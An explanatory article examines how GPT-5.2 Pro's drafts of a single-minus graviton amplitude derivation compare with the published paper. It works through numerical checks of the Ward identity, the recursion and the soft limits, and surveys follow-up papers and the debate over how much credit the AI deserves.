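| Symmetry argument | Absent | Main text and Appendix C |

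The published text is closest to the model's in the proof from the recursion. The proof has the same steps in the same order, and several sentences match the second draft almost word for word.

The published version, however, is slightly less complete than the model's draft. It omits the weighted-variance identity and the model's proof that the sign of [n,A] depends only on whether the set A contains the outlier. It replaces the proof with the phrase "One can convince oneself".

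Appendix B follows the first draft instead, because the second had condensed this material. Both the appendix and the first draft call the Berends–Giele current a "planar" form factor, while the second draft drops the word "planar". The term suits gluons because their diagrams keep a fixed order, but gravitons have no such order.

The authors also added a formula there that neither draft contains. The recursion defines each number M̄_S in terms of the numbers for smaller blocks, so one can keep substituting until only single gravitons are left. This gives a sum over branching diagrams whose end points are the n − 1 plus gravitons. The paper calls these diagrams Feynman trees to distinguish them from the spanning trees, which it calls Cayley trees. In a Feynman tree, the root must have at least two branches and every later branching point at least three. Five gravitons require five such trees.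 In one, all four plus gravitons attach directly to the root, and in the other four, three of them meet at a branching point first. Six gravitons require 16 trees. The calculation is still long, because each branching point contributes a sum over spanning trees.

The authors changed the abstract's description of the simple formula from "a product of n − 2 positive sums of absolute square brackets" in the second draft to a product of soft factors in the published paper. The new wording lets a physicist see where the sums come from.

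OpenAI called the model's text "an excellent preliminary draft" in a post by Alex Lupsasca, one of the paper's authors. This fits the derivation, which needed little rewriting, but is too generous for the draft as a whole. The prefactor was wrong, the introduction was a placeholder at the user's request, and the argument the authors chose to present first was missing.

### The symmetry argument

The new argument uses a Ward identity, which is a relation between amplitudes that follows from a symmetry. The symmetry here is Lw(1+∞). For the one-outlier chamber, the identity reads

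M_{1…n} = ½ Σ_{i≠s} |[si]| M_ŝ, with λ̃_i replaced by λ̃_i + λ̃_s in the i-th term.

Here s is any outgoing graviton except the outlier, and M_ŝ is the amplitude for the other n − 1 gravitons. Each term removes graviton s and gives its momentum to graviton i, so the total momentum still balances. In the term where the incoming graviton n receives the momentum, M_ŝ looks unchanged because the authors write it using only the outgoing λ̃'s.

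Expanding the right-hand side in powers of λ̃_s connects the identity to the soft theorems. The first term is the leading soft theorem, including the factor of ½ the model had found. The next is the subleading theorem, in the form the model probably meant to write in red. The expansion continues to higher powers, and Lw(1+∞) relates all the terms. The model's uncertain formula was part of the relation the authors later used to generate the whole amplitude.

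The identity expresses each amplitude in terms of amplitudes with one fewer graviton, starting from the familiar three-graviton amplitude, M_{123} = |[12]|.

The four-graviton amplitude comes from ordering the gravitons as z̃₁ < z̃₂ < z̃₄ < z̃₃, so that graviton 3 is the outlier, and removing graviton 1. With a = |[12]|, b = |[13]| and c = |[23]|, the smaller amplitude is M_{234} = c, and there are three terms.

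If graviton 2 takes up the momentum, |[23]| becomes b + c, because [13] and [23] have the same sign. This term has weight a. If graviton 3 takes it up, [12] enters with the opposite sign and |[23]| becomes c − a, with weight b. (The condition z̃₂ < z̃₄ guarantees that c is larger than a.) If incoming graviton 4 takes it up, the amplitude remains c, and its weight is |[14]| = a + b by momentum conservation. Therefore

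M_{1234} = ½ [a(b + c) + b(c − a) + (a + b)c] = (a + b)c.

This is the product formula for four gravitons. For z̃ = 0, 1 and 5 with energies of 1, the three terms are 9, 15 and 24, and half their sum is 24.

### From four gravitons to any number

For larger n, the authors start from the product formula as a guess and prove by induction that it satisfies the identity. Let S_i be the sum of |[ij]| over all outgoing gravitons j above graviton i. The claim is that

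M_{1…n} = S₁S₂⋯S_{n−2}.

The proof assumes the product form for n − 1 gravitons and inserts it into the identity. The terms on the right separate into two groups that each add up to the full product, and the factor of ½ reduces these two copies to one.

The simplest case is removing graviton 1, which has the lowest z̃. Momentum conservation gives |[1n]| = S₁, so the term in which the incoming graviton takes up the momentum already equals the whole product, S₁ times the smaller amplitude. The other terms form a telescoping sum, in which each term is the difference between two consecutive numbers in a sequence and everything except the first number cancels.

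The five gravitons from the previous section, with outgoing z̃ = 0, 1, 2 and 9 and energies of 1, show the cancellation:

| Graviton that takes up the momentum | Size of [1i] | Four-graviton amplitude | Contribution | As a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 140 | 140 | 756 − 616 |
| 3 | 2 | 128 | 256 | 616 − 360 |
| 4 | 9 | 40 | 360 | 360 − 0 |
| 5 (incoming) | 12 | 63 | 756 | – |

The first three contributions add up to 756, and the last is also 756. Half of the total is 756, which matches the earlier results from the product formula and the tree sum.

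This case also explains the phrase "product of soft factors". The leading soft factor of graviton 1 is half the sum of the sizes of its brackets, which equals S₁ in this chamber. So M_{1…n} is exactly S₁M_{2…n}, even when graviton 1 is not soft. Graviton 2 is then the lowest of those left and contributes S₂, and so on until three gravitons remain. Their amplitude is the last factor.

### The analyticity assumption

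The derivation requires an assumption that the recursion does not. According to the paper's abstract, the Ward identity generates the amplitudes when "combined with suitable analyticity assumptions". Within a chamber, the amplitude must be a smooth function of the momenta, with no further walls where its formula changes. Appendix C allows for "possible additional bulk walls" besides those where two gravitons have equal z̃, and its induction applies between walls.

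The identity can fail when a shift crosses a wall. In the five-graviton example, giving graviton 1's momentum to graviton 3 lowers graviton 3's z̃ from 2 to 1, the same value as graviton 2's. If graviton 1 had more energy, graviton 3's z̃ would fall below graviton 2's, and the smaller amplitude would need a different ordering.

For example, raise graviton 1's energy to 3 and graviton 4's z̃ to 15, and leave the other values alone. The incoming graviton still has z̃ = 3, so the momenta stay in the chamber, and the product formula gives

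54 × 15 × 13 = 10,530.

Inserting the correct four-graviton amplitudes into the Ward identity gives 10,962 instead. The discrepancy comes entirely from the term in which graviton 3 passes graviton 2.

This does not contradict the paper, because the authors assume at this step that graviton s has much less energy than graviton i. If that energy is small enough, no graviton passes another. If the amplitude is one polynomial throughout the chamber, its form at low energy determines it at every energy. In Appendix C, the authors also state more broadly that the shifts do not cross walls, which is true only under the low-energy condition.

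The recursion shows that the assumption holds in this chamber. Every relevant sign there depends only on the ordering and on which piece contains the outlier, so the amplitude has no hidden walls. The symmetry argument is shorter and shows why the answer is a product of soft factors, but it relies on the model's longer derivation to rule out hidden walls.

The idea of looking for this symmetry came before the recorded session. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues had predicted that the results should transform under Lw(1+∞), and that text was in the model's first prompt. Guevara had also used the method before, when he, Himwich and Miller generated Hodges' formula from a Ward identity of the same symmetry in 2025.

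According to OpenAI, the team found that the amplitudes were consistent with the symmetry "after further interaction with GPT‑5.2 Pro". The post links only to a transcript of the initial exchange, so outsiders can't tell whether the model later proposed the Ward identity, worked out the induction or checked an argument that the physicists had given it. "Consistent" is also weaker than the abstract's "generated", which means that the symmetry determines the amplitudes, given the assumptions.

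### Credit and versions

The published paper credits both GPT-5.2 Pro and a new internal OpenAI model with a significant role "at all stages". OpenAI's March post names only GPT-5.2 Pro, which is also the model named on the first page of the transcript.

The gluon paper was more specific, crediting one model with the formula and another with the proof. No public account links the internal model to a particular step of the graviton work. It could have worked on the extension OpenAI mentioned on 13 February, on the symmetry argument or on checking the draft, but these are guesses. The graviton paper's wording makes it unlikely that the released conversation contains all of the AI's work.

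According to Lupsasca's post, the team spent much of the time after the gluon result confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing, and less of it forming conjectures. The dates fit this account, since the model's thinking in the recorded session took hours and the paper took about two more weeks.

Guevara and colleagues posted a second version of the graviton paper on 9 March, five days after the first. OpenAI's March announcement calls the paper a preprint and invites feedback, but does not mention a journal. In February, OpenAI had written that the gluon paper was "being submitted for publication".

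## How the result was checked

In its March post, OpenAI described the final formulas as "verified analytically and checked for consistency with known physical limits", but neither the post nor the graviton paper states who did this. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues mentioned checking the solution by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion. The graviton paper has no such sentence, but it contains enough mathematics for readers to repeat most of the checks.

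Lupsasca, who wrote the post, also called it "a significant shift" that checking and writing up now took most of the effort. He didn't say how many hours this took or separate checking from writing, so it's unclear how much of the 20 days between the two papers went into checking. Some of that time may also have gone into the symmetry argument, which was new research.

The released session doesn't show this shift toward checking. Only two of its twelve timed replies were to requests to verify a formula or work out test cases, and they account for about 62 of the 329 minutes of thinking. If checking dominated the project, most of it happened outside the transcript.

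### The checks on record

| Check | Errors it could reveal | Who did it, as far as the record shows | Independent of the model's derivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from a recursion equivalent to Feynman diagrams | Missing diagrams, wrong signs | GPT-5.2 Pro | No, this is the derivation |
| Cases with three to five gravitons | Wrong number of brackets, wrong overall factor | GPT-5.2 Pro; for the short four-graviton formula, not stated | Partly, since the three-graviton amplitude was already known |
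| Symmetry under relabeling | Mistakes in how the recursion treats the graviton it singles out | Not stated | Yes, the recursion doesn't impose it |
| Soft limits | Amplitudes for n and n − 1 gravitons that don't fit together | GPT-5.2 Pro | Yes, once the soft theorem has the right factor |
| Ward identity of Lw(1+∞) | Wrong formula in the one-outlier chamber | Not stated | Yes, but it needs two extra assumptions |

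The third column lists no humans. The physicists probably worked through the algebra, since somebody corrected the exponents in the draft's prefactor, but neither the paper nor the post describes that work.

### Four gravitons from three diagrams

With four gravitons, one can skip the tree sums and add up the Feynman diagrams directly. Neither the transcript nor the paper includes this calculation, although it takes only a few lines. In each diagram, two of the three plus gravitons merge, and the result meets the third plus graviton and graviton 4. There are three ways to choose the pair. After LSZ reduction, each diagram has one denominator left:

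[12]²[34]² / (p₁₂² + iε) + [13]²[24]² / (p₁₃² + iε) + [14]²[23]² / (p₂₃² + iε).

Here p₁₂ is the total momentum of gravitons 1 and 2, and so on. Momentum conservation ties all the differences between the z's to a single number t:

z₁ − z₂ = t[34], z₁ − z₃ = t[42], z₂ − z₃ = t[14].

Since p₁₂² = (z₁ − z₂)[12], the first term becomes [12][34] / (t ± iε), where the sign in front of iε is the sign of [12][34]. The other two terms work the same way, with the products [13][42] and [14][23].

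Take the momenta used earlier, with ω = (1, 1, 1, −3) and z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2). The brackets are

[12] = −1, [13] = −5, [23] = −4, [14] = 6, [24] = 3, [34] = −9,

so the three products are 9, 15 and −24. The diagrams add up to

9/(t + iε) + 15/(t + iε) − 24/(t − iε).

Away from t = 0 this is (9 + 15 − 24)/t, which is zero, as the standard argument requires. But the last denominator has the opposite sign of iε, so the sum can be rewritten as

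24 × [1/(t + iε) − 1/(t − iε)].

The expression in brackets is the spike from the first section, and its coefficient, 24, is the stripped amplitude.

The three products add up to zero for any momenta, because of an identity for two-component spinors. The positive and negative products therefore have totals of equal size, each half the sum of the three products' absolute values. This gives the four-graviton formula that Guevara and colleagues print, with one term for each diagram. Relabeling the gravitons only reorders the diagrams, so the formula's symmetry under relabeling is obvious.

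The other formulas give the same number:

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General four-graviton formula | ½ (1 × 9 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 4) | 24 |
| Product formula | (1 + 5) × 4 | 24 |
| Product of soft factors | ½ (1 + 5 + 6) × ½ (1 + 4 + 3) | 24 |

The last two formulas have to agree because they are the same expression, rewritten with momentum conservation. Only comparing one of them with the general formula is a real test. If the model had ignored the step functions in its tree sum, for instance, it would have found 29 instead.

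For four gravitons, the Ward identity adds nothing to the general formula. Both have the same three terms, which are 9, 15 and 24 before halving. If graviton 2 absorbs the momentum of graviton 1, the remaining three-graviton amplitude equals the size of [34], and its weight equals the size of [12]. The other two terms match in the same way. The four-graviton identity therefore holds throughout the half-collinear regime, without restriction to a chamber.

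### Singling out a different graviton

The recursion treats certain groups of gravitons, called blocks, as single particles. Blocks first matter when there are five gravitons. Comparing the recursion with the product formula doesn't test the block terms, because they all vanish in the chamber when the recursion singles out the incoming graviton, as it normally does. The agreement there tests only V̄, the sum over trees in which the signs agree on every link.

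Relabeling the gravitons is a better test. The stripped amplitude should stay the same if the recursion singles out a different graviton and builds its trees on the other four. Guevara and colleagues briefly justify this symmetry by saying that their choice of frame absorbs all dependence on helicity, but they don't show a five-graviton calculation.

The earlier five-graviton example works here too. The outgoing gravitons have energies of 1 and z̃ = 0, 1, 2 and 9, the incoming one has ω = −4 and z̃ = 3, and the product formula gives 756. If the recursion singles out graviton 1 instead of graviton 5, most of its parts contribute:

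| Part of the recursion | Contribution |
|---|---|
| V̄ for gravitons 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 24 × 7 × 9 = 1,512 |
| V for the same gravitons | −(8 × 5 × 15) = −600 |
| Block of 3, 4 and 5 | −(1 × 28) = −28 |
| Block of 2, 4 and 5 | −(2 × 64) = −128 |
| The other two blocks | 0 |
| Total | 756 |

Without the blocks the answer would be 912, so this test would have exposed a mistake in them. (One of the brackets in the step functions is zero for these momenta, but only in trees that another link already excludes.) A single example doesn't prove the symmetry, but the two calculations use different trees and brackets, so a faulty recursion seems unlikely to produce 756 both times.

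### A soft graviton outside the decay region

OpenAI probably meant soft limits when it wrote "known physical limits". The authors dropped the soft theorems from the model's list of consistency requirements. They used the theorems only through the Ward identity, which they applied only in the chamber.

For five gravitons outside the chamber, the only recorded soft check is therefore the one in OpenAI's transcript, where the model reported a numerical test without giving any numbers. It is possible to repeat that test with a case that nobody could mistake for the decay region. Take

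λ̃₁ = x(3, 4), λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (1, 3), λ̃₄ = (−1, −1),

with λ̃₅ fixed by momentum conservation and x a small positive number. Two gravitons come in and three go out, and in no frame does one come in alone.

As x goes to zero, the other four gravitons have the amplitude

½ (3 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 4.

The brackets of graviton 1 with gravitons 2 to 5 have sizes 4x, 5x, x and 2x, and half their sum is 6x. The leading soft theorem therefore predicts 24x for the five-graviton amplitude.

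For x below 1/4, the recursion gives

| Part of the recursion | Contribution |
|---|---|
| V̄ for gravitons 1 to 4 | 36x + 52x² + 20x³ |
| V for the same gravitons | −8x |
| Block of 2, 3 and 4 | −4x |
| Block of 1, 2 and 4 | −4x² − 20x³ |
| The other two blocks | 0 |
| Total | 24x + 48x² |

The ratio of this amplitude to the prediction is 1 + 2x. It tends to 1 as x goes to 0, so the model's claim holds in this case. At x = 0.01, the amplitude is 0.2448 and the prediction is 0.24. The blocks matter here too, because without them the leading term would be 28x.

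### What the symmetry route adds

The symmetry argument gives the product formula without using the recursion, but it assumes that the Ward identity holds for single-minus amplitudes and that the amplitude is analytic throughout the chamber.

The agreement is a useful check on the model's derivation, because a missing factor or a forgotten class of trees in the recursion would almost certainly have spoiled it. The physicists put the product formula into the identity as a guess, so they knew the answer they were looking for. The mathematics still holds, because within the chamber the identity and the three-graviton amplitude allow only one answer.

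The agreement is also evidence that the Ward identity applies to single-minus amplitudes, the less certain of the two assumptions, because the recursion needs neither. A physicist who already trusts either the recursion or the symmetry can take the agreement as some evidence for the other, but it doesn't fully confirm both at once.

In a footnote, Guevara and colleagues write that they don't know whether the symmetry can also generate the amplitudes outside the decay region. The soft-graviton example gives a hint. Applied to those momenta, the identity has four terms:

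| Graviton that absorbs graviton 1's momentum | Weight times four-graviton amplitude |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16x + 48x² |
| 3 | 20x + 50x² + 20x³ |
| 4 | 4x − 2x² − 20x³ |
| 5 | 8x |

They add up to 48x + 96x², and half of that, 24x + 48x², matches the recursion's answer. So the identity holds at least at some points outside the decay region, if graviton 1 has low enough energy. This doesn't generate the whole amplitude there, because without the analyticity assumption, the amplitude's behavior for one soft graviton doesn't determine it when all the energies are large.

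### Assumptions that the checks share

Every calculation above uses Feynman's iε prescription. In ordinary spacetime, the direction of time gives a physical justification for this choice. Klein space has two time directions, so the justification is less clear there, and the gluon paper mentions that physicists have considered other prescriptions.

Whether the amplitude is nonzero depends on the iε prescription. In the four-graviton example, reversing the sign of every iε changes the stripped amplitude from 24 to −24. Using the average of the two prescriptions for each denominator, known as the principal value, gives (9 + 15 − 24)/t, which is zero even at t = 0. The amplitude is symmetric under relabeling in all three cases, so checking that symmetry can't distinguish between them. This dependence doesn't make the result wrong, since Feynman's prescription is standard and the paper explicitly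 uses it, but more algebra of the same kind won't remove the dependence.

Another shared premise is the starting recursion, which the user typed into the second prompt. The recursion describes self-dual gravity, but the paper's title refers to gravitons in general. Miller connects the two by deriving the self-dual theory from Einstein's, keeping only terms of first order in the minus-helicity field. In the gauge he uses, every vertex has at least one minus end. A tree with V vertices and one outer minus graviton has exactly V minus ends, so each vertex must have exactly one. Only the self-dual vertex meets this condition, so self-dual gravity includes every single-minus tree diagram of Einstein's theory.

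A typing error in the recursion would have affected everything the model derived from it. The three-graviton case is a partial check, because its answer was already known and a wrong power of [A,B] would have changed it. Miller's proof that the tree formula solves the recursion for generic momenta is a stronger one, because he wrote it out separately, but it doesn't cover the half-collinear momenta, where the delta functions appear.

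### What is missing

Neither OpenAI's post nor the paper includes a log of human checks, code, a table of numerical values or a computer-checked proof. The transcript ends before the review that turned the drafts into a paper.

The easiest check to add would have been a short program to evaluate the five-graviton amplitude at thousands of random momenta, singling out each graviton in turn. That amplitude has only 44 terms. Six gravitons would be a stronger test because the recursion has more kinds of blocks, and that calculation is tedious by hand.

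A computer-checked proof would help most with the singular steps in deriving the recursion, which multiply delta functions by denominators that vanish at the same point. Such products aren't always well defined, and the model dropped a delta function in this part of the derivation, during LSZ reduction. Once the recursion is in place, the product formula follows from a short argument about trees that a careful reader can verify in an afternoon.

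The published text also has a few small slips. The simple formula has a kink where a square bracket vanishes, so its first derivative jumps and its second derivative contains a delta function, but the introduction places the delta function in the first derivative. The definition of the soft factors sums over i, although the bracket contains j. These slips don't affect the results, but a thorough final read would usually catch them.

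*Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026), posted in April, provides a partial outside check. It reports matching half-collinear results from a different method, mostly for gluons but with one example from self-dual gravity.

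## Reception and later work, March to December 2026

Other physicists began building on the graviton result within weeks. By August, they and some of the original authors had extended it to supersymmetric theories, derived it by other methods and used it to test a conjecture about quantum gravity. None of the papers discussed below disputes the formulas. The importance of the amplitudes and the amount of credit the AI deserves for them remain open to argument.

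### A supersymmetric version, calculated with Claude

In late March, Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) at Queen Mary University of London added supersymmetry to both the gluon and the graviton amplitudes in an early extension, *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*. In a supersymmetric theory, each gluon or graviton belongs to a family of particles with different spins, and one expression can cover the whole family. For gluons, they also proved that the new amplitudes have a hidden symmetry already known from the ordinary amplitudes of the same theory.

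They had to find a new proof because the usual one relies on BCFW recursion. This method shifts the momenta of two particles until a denominator vanishes, then uses that point to split the amplitude into smaller ones. In the half-collinear regime, the relevant denominators vanish whatever the shift, so there is no isolated point at which to split the amplitude.

Brandhuber and colleagues also argue that the single-minus amplitudes are less exceptional than they look. In Klein space, every tree amplitude, including the MHV amplitudes with two minus particles, has delta-function terms at half-collinear momenta. Physicists usually ignore these terms because the rest of the amplitude is nonzero, but they make up the whole of a single-minus amplitude.

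The abstract of the graviton paper states that the amplitudes exist in Klein space "or for complexified momenta". Brandhuber and colleagues qualify this claim. They say the old statement that the amplitudes vanish is literally true for complex momenta if one treats tree amplitudes in the usual way, as functions without an iε. The spikes appear only when one restricts the momenta to real values, and finding their complex counterpart is an open problem.

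The other correction is a technical change to the definition of the stripped amplitude. Reversing the signs of both of a particle's spinors leaves its momentum unchanged but can change some signs inside the stripped amplitude as originally defined. Brandhuber and colleagues rewrite the brackets to prevent this. Their change doesn't affect the values in the frame the graviton paper uses for its calculations.

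### Graviton amplitudes built from gluon amplitudes

Mattia Serrani and Evgeny Skvortsov of the University of Mons found a more direct link between the two original papers. In *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, they show that the amplitudes of every self-dual theory can be built from gluon amplitudes. The revised version shows how to do this for any number of gravitons.

The recipe keeps one outgoing graviton first and the incoming one last, and puts the others between them in every possible order. For each order, one adds up the square brackets of each outgoing graviton after the first with all the gravitons before it, then multiplies these sums together. One then multiplies the result by the stripped gluon amplitude for the same order, which is −1, 0 or 1 in the decay region. Adding the results for all the orders gives the graviton amplitude.

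The five gravitons used earlier, with outgoing z̃ = 0, 1, 2 and 9 and energies of 1, require six orders:

| Order of the outgoing z̃'s | Product of bracket sums | Gluon amplitude | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 9 | −72 | −1 | 72 |
| 0, 1, 9, 2 | 68 | 1 | 68 |
| 0, 2, 1, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 9, 1 | 256 | 1 | 256 |
| 0, 9, 1, 2 | −252 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 9, 2, 1 | −360 | −1 | 360 |

The total is again 756. The recipe also works outside the one-outlier chamber. For z̃ = 0, 1, 4 and 7 it gives 516, the same as the sum over trees. But it requires (n − 2)! orders instead of a single product.

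Serrani and Skvortsov wanted the result mainly for higher-spin gravity, a family of hypothetical theories with massless particles of spin greater than two. These theories seemed to have no scattering in flat spacetime, which had been the main obstacle to applying them there. The self-dual versions are now known to have some scattering, at least at half-collinear momenta. The paper's acknowledgments don't mention AI.

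### A test of matrix theory

The most ambitious follow-up, *Single-Minus Graviton Amplitudes from Matrix Theory* (Guevara, Lupsasca et al., 2026), appeared in August. It calculated the amplitudes in a theory that doesn't contain gravitons in any obvious way. Three of the five original authors worked on it with Juan Maldacena of the Institute for Advanced Study.

The BFSS conjecture, named after Banks, Fischler, Shenker and Susskind, is that M-theory, a proposed eleven-dimensional theory of quantum gravity, is equivalent to the quantum mechanics of nine very large matrices. Physicists can test it by calculating the same graviton amplitude in both theories, but the matrix calculation is usually too hard. Supersymmetry makes a few cases manageable, and Herderschee and Maldacena had already worked out the three-graviton case. Half-collinear gravitons preserve some supersymmetry for any number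 of particles, so they were natural candidates for the next test.

In the calculation, the decay runs in reverse, with n − 1 gravitons merging into one. Rolling two of the dimensions up into circles turns each graviton's λ̃ into a pair of whole numbers, N and k. Up to a constant, the absolute value of [ij] becomes that of N_i k_j − N_j k_i. The amplitude then equals an index, a signed count of the stable states of a web of strings carrying these numbers as charges.

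The strings end on surfaces called D3-branes. As a brane moves, the index stays the same until the web can split in two, where it jumps by an amount that Ashoke Sen had worked out. Detaching the strings one at a time therefore gives the index as a product. For example, if three gravitons have N = 1 and k = 0, 1 and 6, detaching the second string contributes a factor of 5 and detaching the first contributes 7. The index is therefore 35, which agrees with the product formula's (1 + 6) × 5.

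Guevara and colleagues find this agreement for any number of gravitons in the one-outlier chamber. They expect it elsewhere too, but leave that for later work. They also assume without proof that Sen's rule applies to the two-dimensional field theory they need. The match is good evidence for both results, since the matrix calculation uses neither the graviton recursion nor GPT-5.2 Pro's spanning trees. It is less independent as a review of the earlier paper, because the two papers share most of their authors.

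The string picture also yields the Ward identity, which relates each amplitude to those with one fewer graviton. A low-energy string picks up the terms with positive brackets when it sweeps in from one side, and those with negative brackets when it sweeps in from the other. Each total equals the full amplitude, so the identity's factor of ½ just averages two equal values. The totals also match in the soft-graviton test from the previous section, where gravitons 3 and 4 together contribute 24x + 48x², and so do gravitons 2 and 5.

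This derivation works in every chamber, but only if the added graviton has low enough energy. Guevara and colleagues now state this limit explicitly, while the graviton paper's appendix was less precise about it. The derivation still needs a starting amplitude in each chamber, and they don't know whether the full Lw(1+∞) symmetry can be used to get the amplitude in one chamber from the amplitude in the next.

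They end with a simpler case, in which n − 2 of the gravitons form a plane gravitational wave and one more graviton passes through it, interacting once with each graviton in the wave. Each interaction can happen at any time, and adding up all the possible times produces one delta function. This accounts for the extra delta functions without any recursion. Only the tree that links every wave graviton directly to the traveling graviton contributes.

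### Mixed uptake among specialists

Strominger also returned to the gluon amplitudes in *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026), written with Heuveline, Ruzziconi and colleagues. They start from a curved spacetime with a boundary and recover the three- and four-gluon amplitudes as the curvature becomes negligible. They leave the gravitational version for later.

In their introduction, they state that only the single-minus amplitudes are nonzero at tree level in self-dual theories. Miller, in his review from the same month, treats these amplitudes as zero apart from a "loophole". Both descriptions are defensible because Miller is referring to generic momenta, while they also include the special ones.

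*Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) is more precise. It states that single-minus gluon amplitudes vanish for generic momenta and credits the 2026 work with confirming a conjecture about the exception. But *Gravitational scattering amplitudes in collinear and high-energy limits* (October 2026) still describes single-minus graviton trees as vanishing and attributes this to conservation of angular momentum. This doesn't affect calculations with real momenta in ordinary spacetime, and it suggests that most people who calculate graviton amplitudes don't need the new result.

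### Do amplitudes in Klein space matter?

One objection is that nothing in nature scatters this way. Brandhuber and colleagues concede that the amplitudes don't contribute to cross sections, the quantities that experiments measure, and list finding a physical role for them as future work.

They defend the new amplitudes by noting that three-particle amplitudes don't exist for real momenta in ordinary spacetime either, yet BCFW recursion builds all the other tree amplitudes from them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the new amplitudes haven't been shown to be building blocks in the same way. BCFW recursion can't detect them, and *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* lists including them in recursion relations as an open problem.

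The matrix-theory calculation is a better answer because it uses the amplitudes to check a conjecture about quantum gravity in cases where very few other checks are possible. The tree-level answer is also exact there, which is an unusual advantage. Quantum corrections in supergravity would have to involve products p_i · p_j, and these all vanish at half-collinear momenta.

The dependence on the iε prescription remains a subtler concern. Serrani and Skvortsov show this dependence explicitly for gluons by attaching an adjustable function to the delta-function part of each internal line. The function equals 1 in Feynman's prescription, and setting it to 0 makes the four-gluon amplitude vanish.

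In March, OpenAI described the work as "a small step" toward reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity. That description seems acceptable if the emphasis is on "small". The later papers have made the amplitudes more useful to theorists but have not brought them closer to being observed.

### Could experts have made the same extension?

OpenAI wrote that the step from gluons to gravitons "would have taken human authors considerable time to derive". The follow-up papers give some reason to doubt this for the general result. According to Brandhuber and colleagues, symmetry and a few other basic requirements fix the three- and four-graviton amplitudes, except for an overall factor. Serrani and Skvortsov's recipe turns the published gluon formula into graviton amplitudes for any number of particles, using a way of organizing amplitudes that physicists had known for more than two decades.

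Their paper appeared about two months after the gluon paper, and they had already seen the graviton paper, so the timing doesn't prove that they would have found the result as quickly without it. But the timing makes it likely that specialists could have produced a correct general formula in weeks or a few months, once they had the gluon result and decided to look.

The short product is harder to dismiss as routine, because it is not apparent from the six-term table above that the total factors into 12 × 9 × 7. Seeing this requires finding the right chamber first, which GPT-5.2 Pro did in a single reply. Its clearest advantage was speed, since the whole recorded session took only hours of thinking.

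### Human direction and OpenAI's stake

Humans also chose the problem and supplied the starting equation, as OpenAI's transcript shows, which limits the claim of autonomy. The same was true of the supersymmetric work. Brandhuber and colleagues report that they did most of their calculations with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Extended, which worked under their supervision, and that they confirmed all of these calculations. They don't credit the model with finding the problem or the central idea.

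AI had a much smaller part in the August paper than in the March work, for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced the main derivation and most of the first draft. "The ideas, arguments and writing on this paper came from the human authors," Guevara and colleagues state in August. An internal OpenAI model helped with some of the analysis, checked numerical factors and did copy editing. AI also had a larger part in the gluon project, where an internal model proved the formula. Strominger nicknamed that model "Super Chat", according to the Harvard Gazette.

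The difference probably has more to do with the task than with the model, so it is not evidence that the models had become less capable. Extending a finished paper to a neighboring theory gives a model a template and a clear target. Connecting graviton amplitudes to string webs requires someone to notice that two distant subjects are related, and Maldacena had already made that connection for three gravitons.

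OpenAI's commercial interest is a stronger reason for caution, since the company announced the result and employed two of the five authors. By August, Strominger listed OpenAI as an affiliation too. The physics doesn't depend on their word, since groups in London and Mons have worked with the formulas and found them consistent with their own methods. The London group used a competitor's AI model to do this.

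Their papers can't show whether a person or a model first found the formulas, because a correct amplitude looks the same either way. The main evidence on that question is still the transcript, which OpenAI chose to release and which covers only part of the project.
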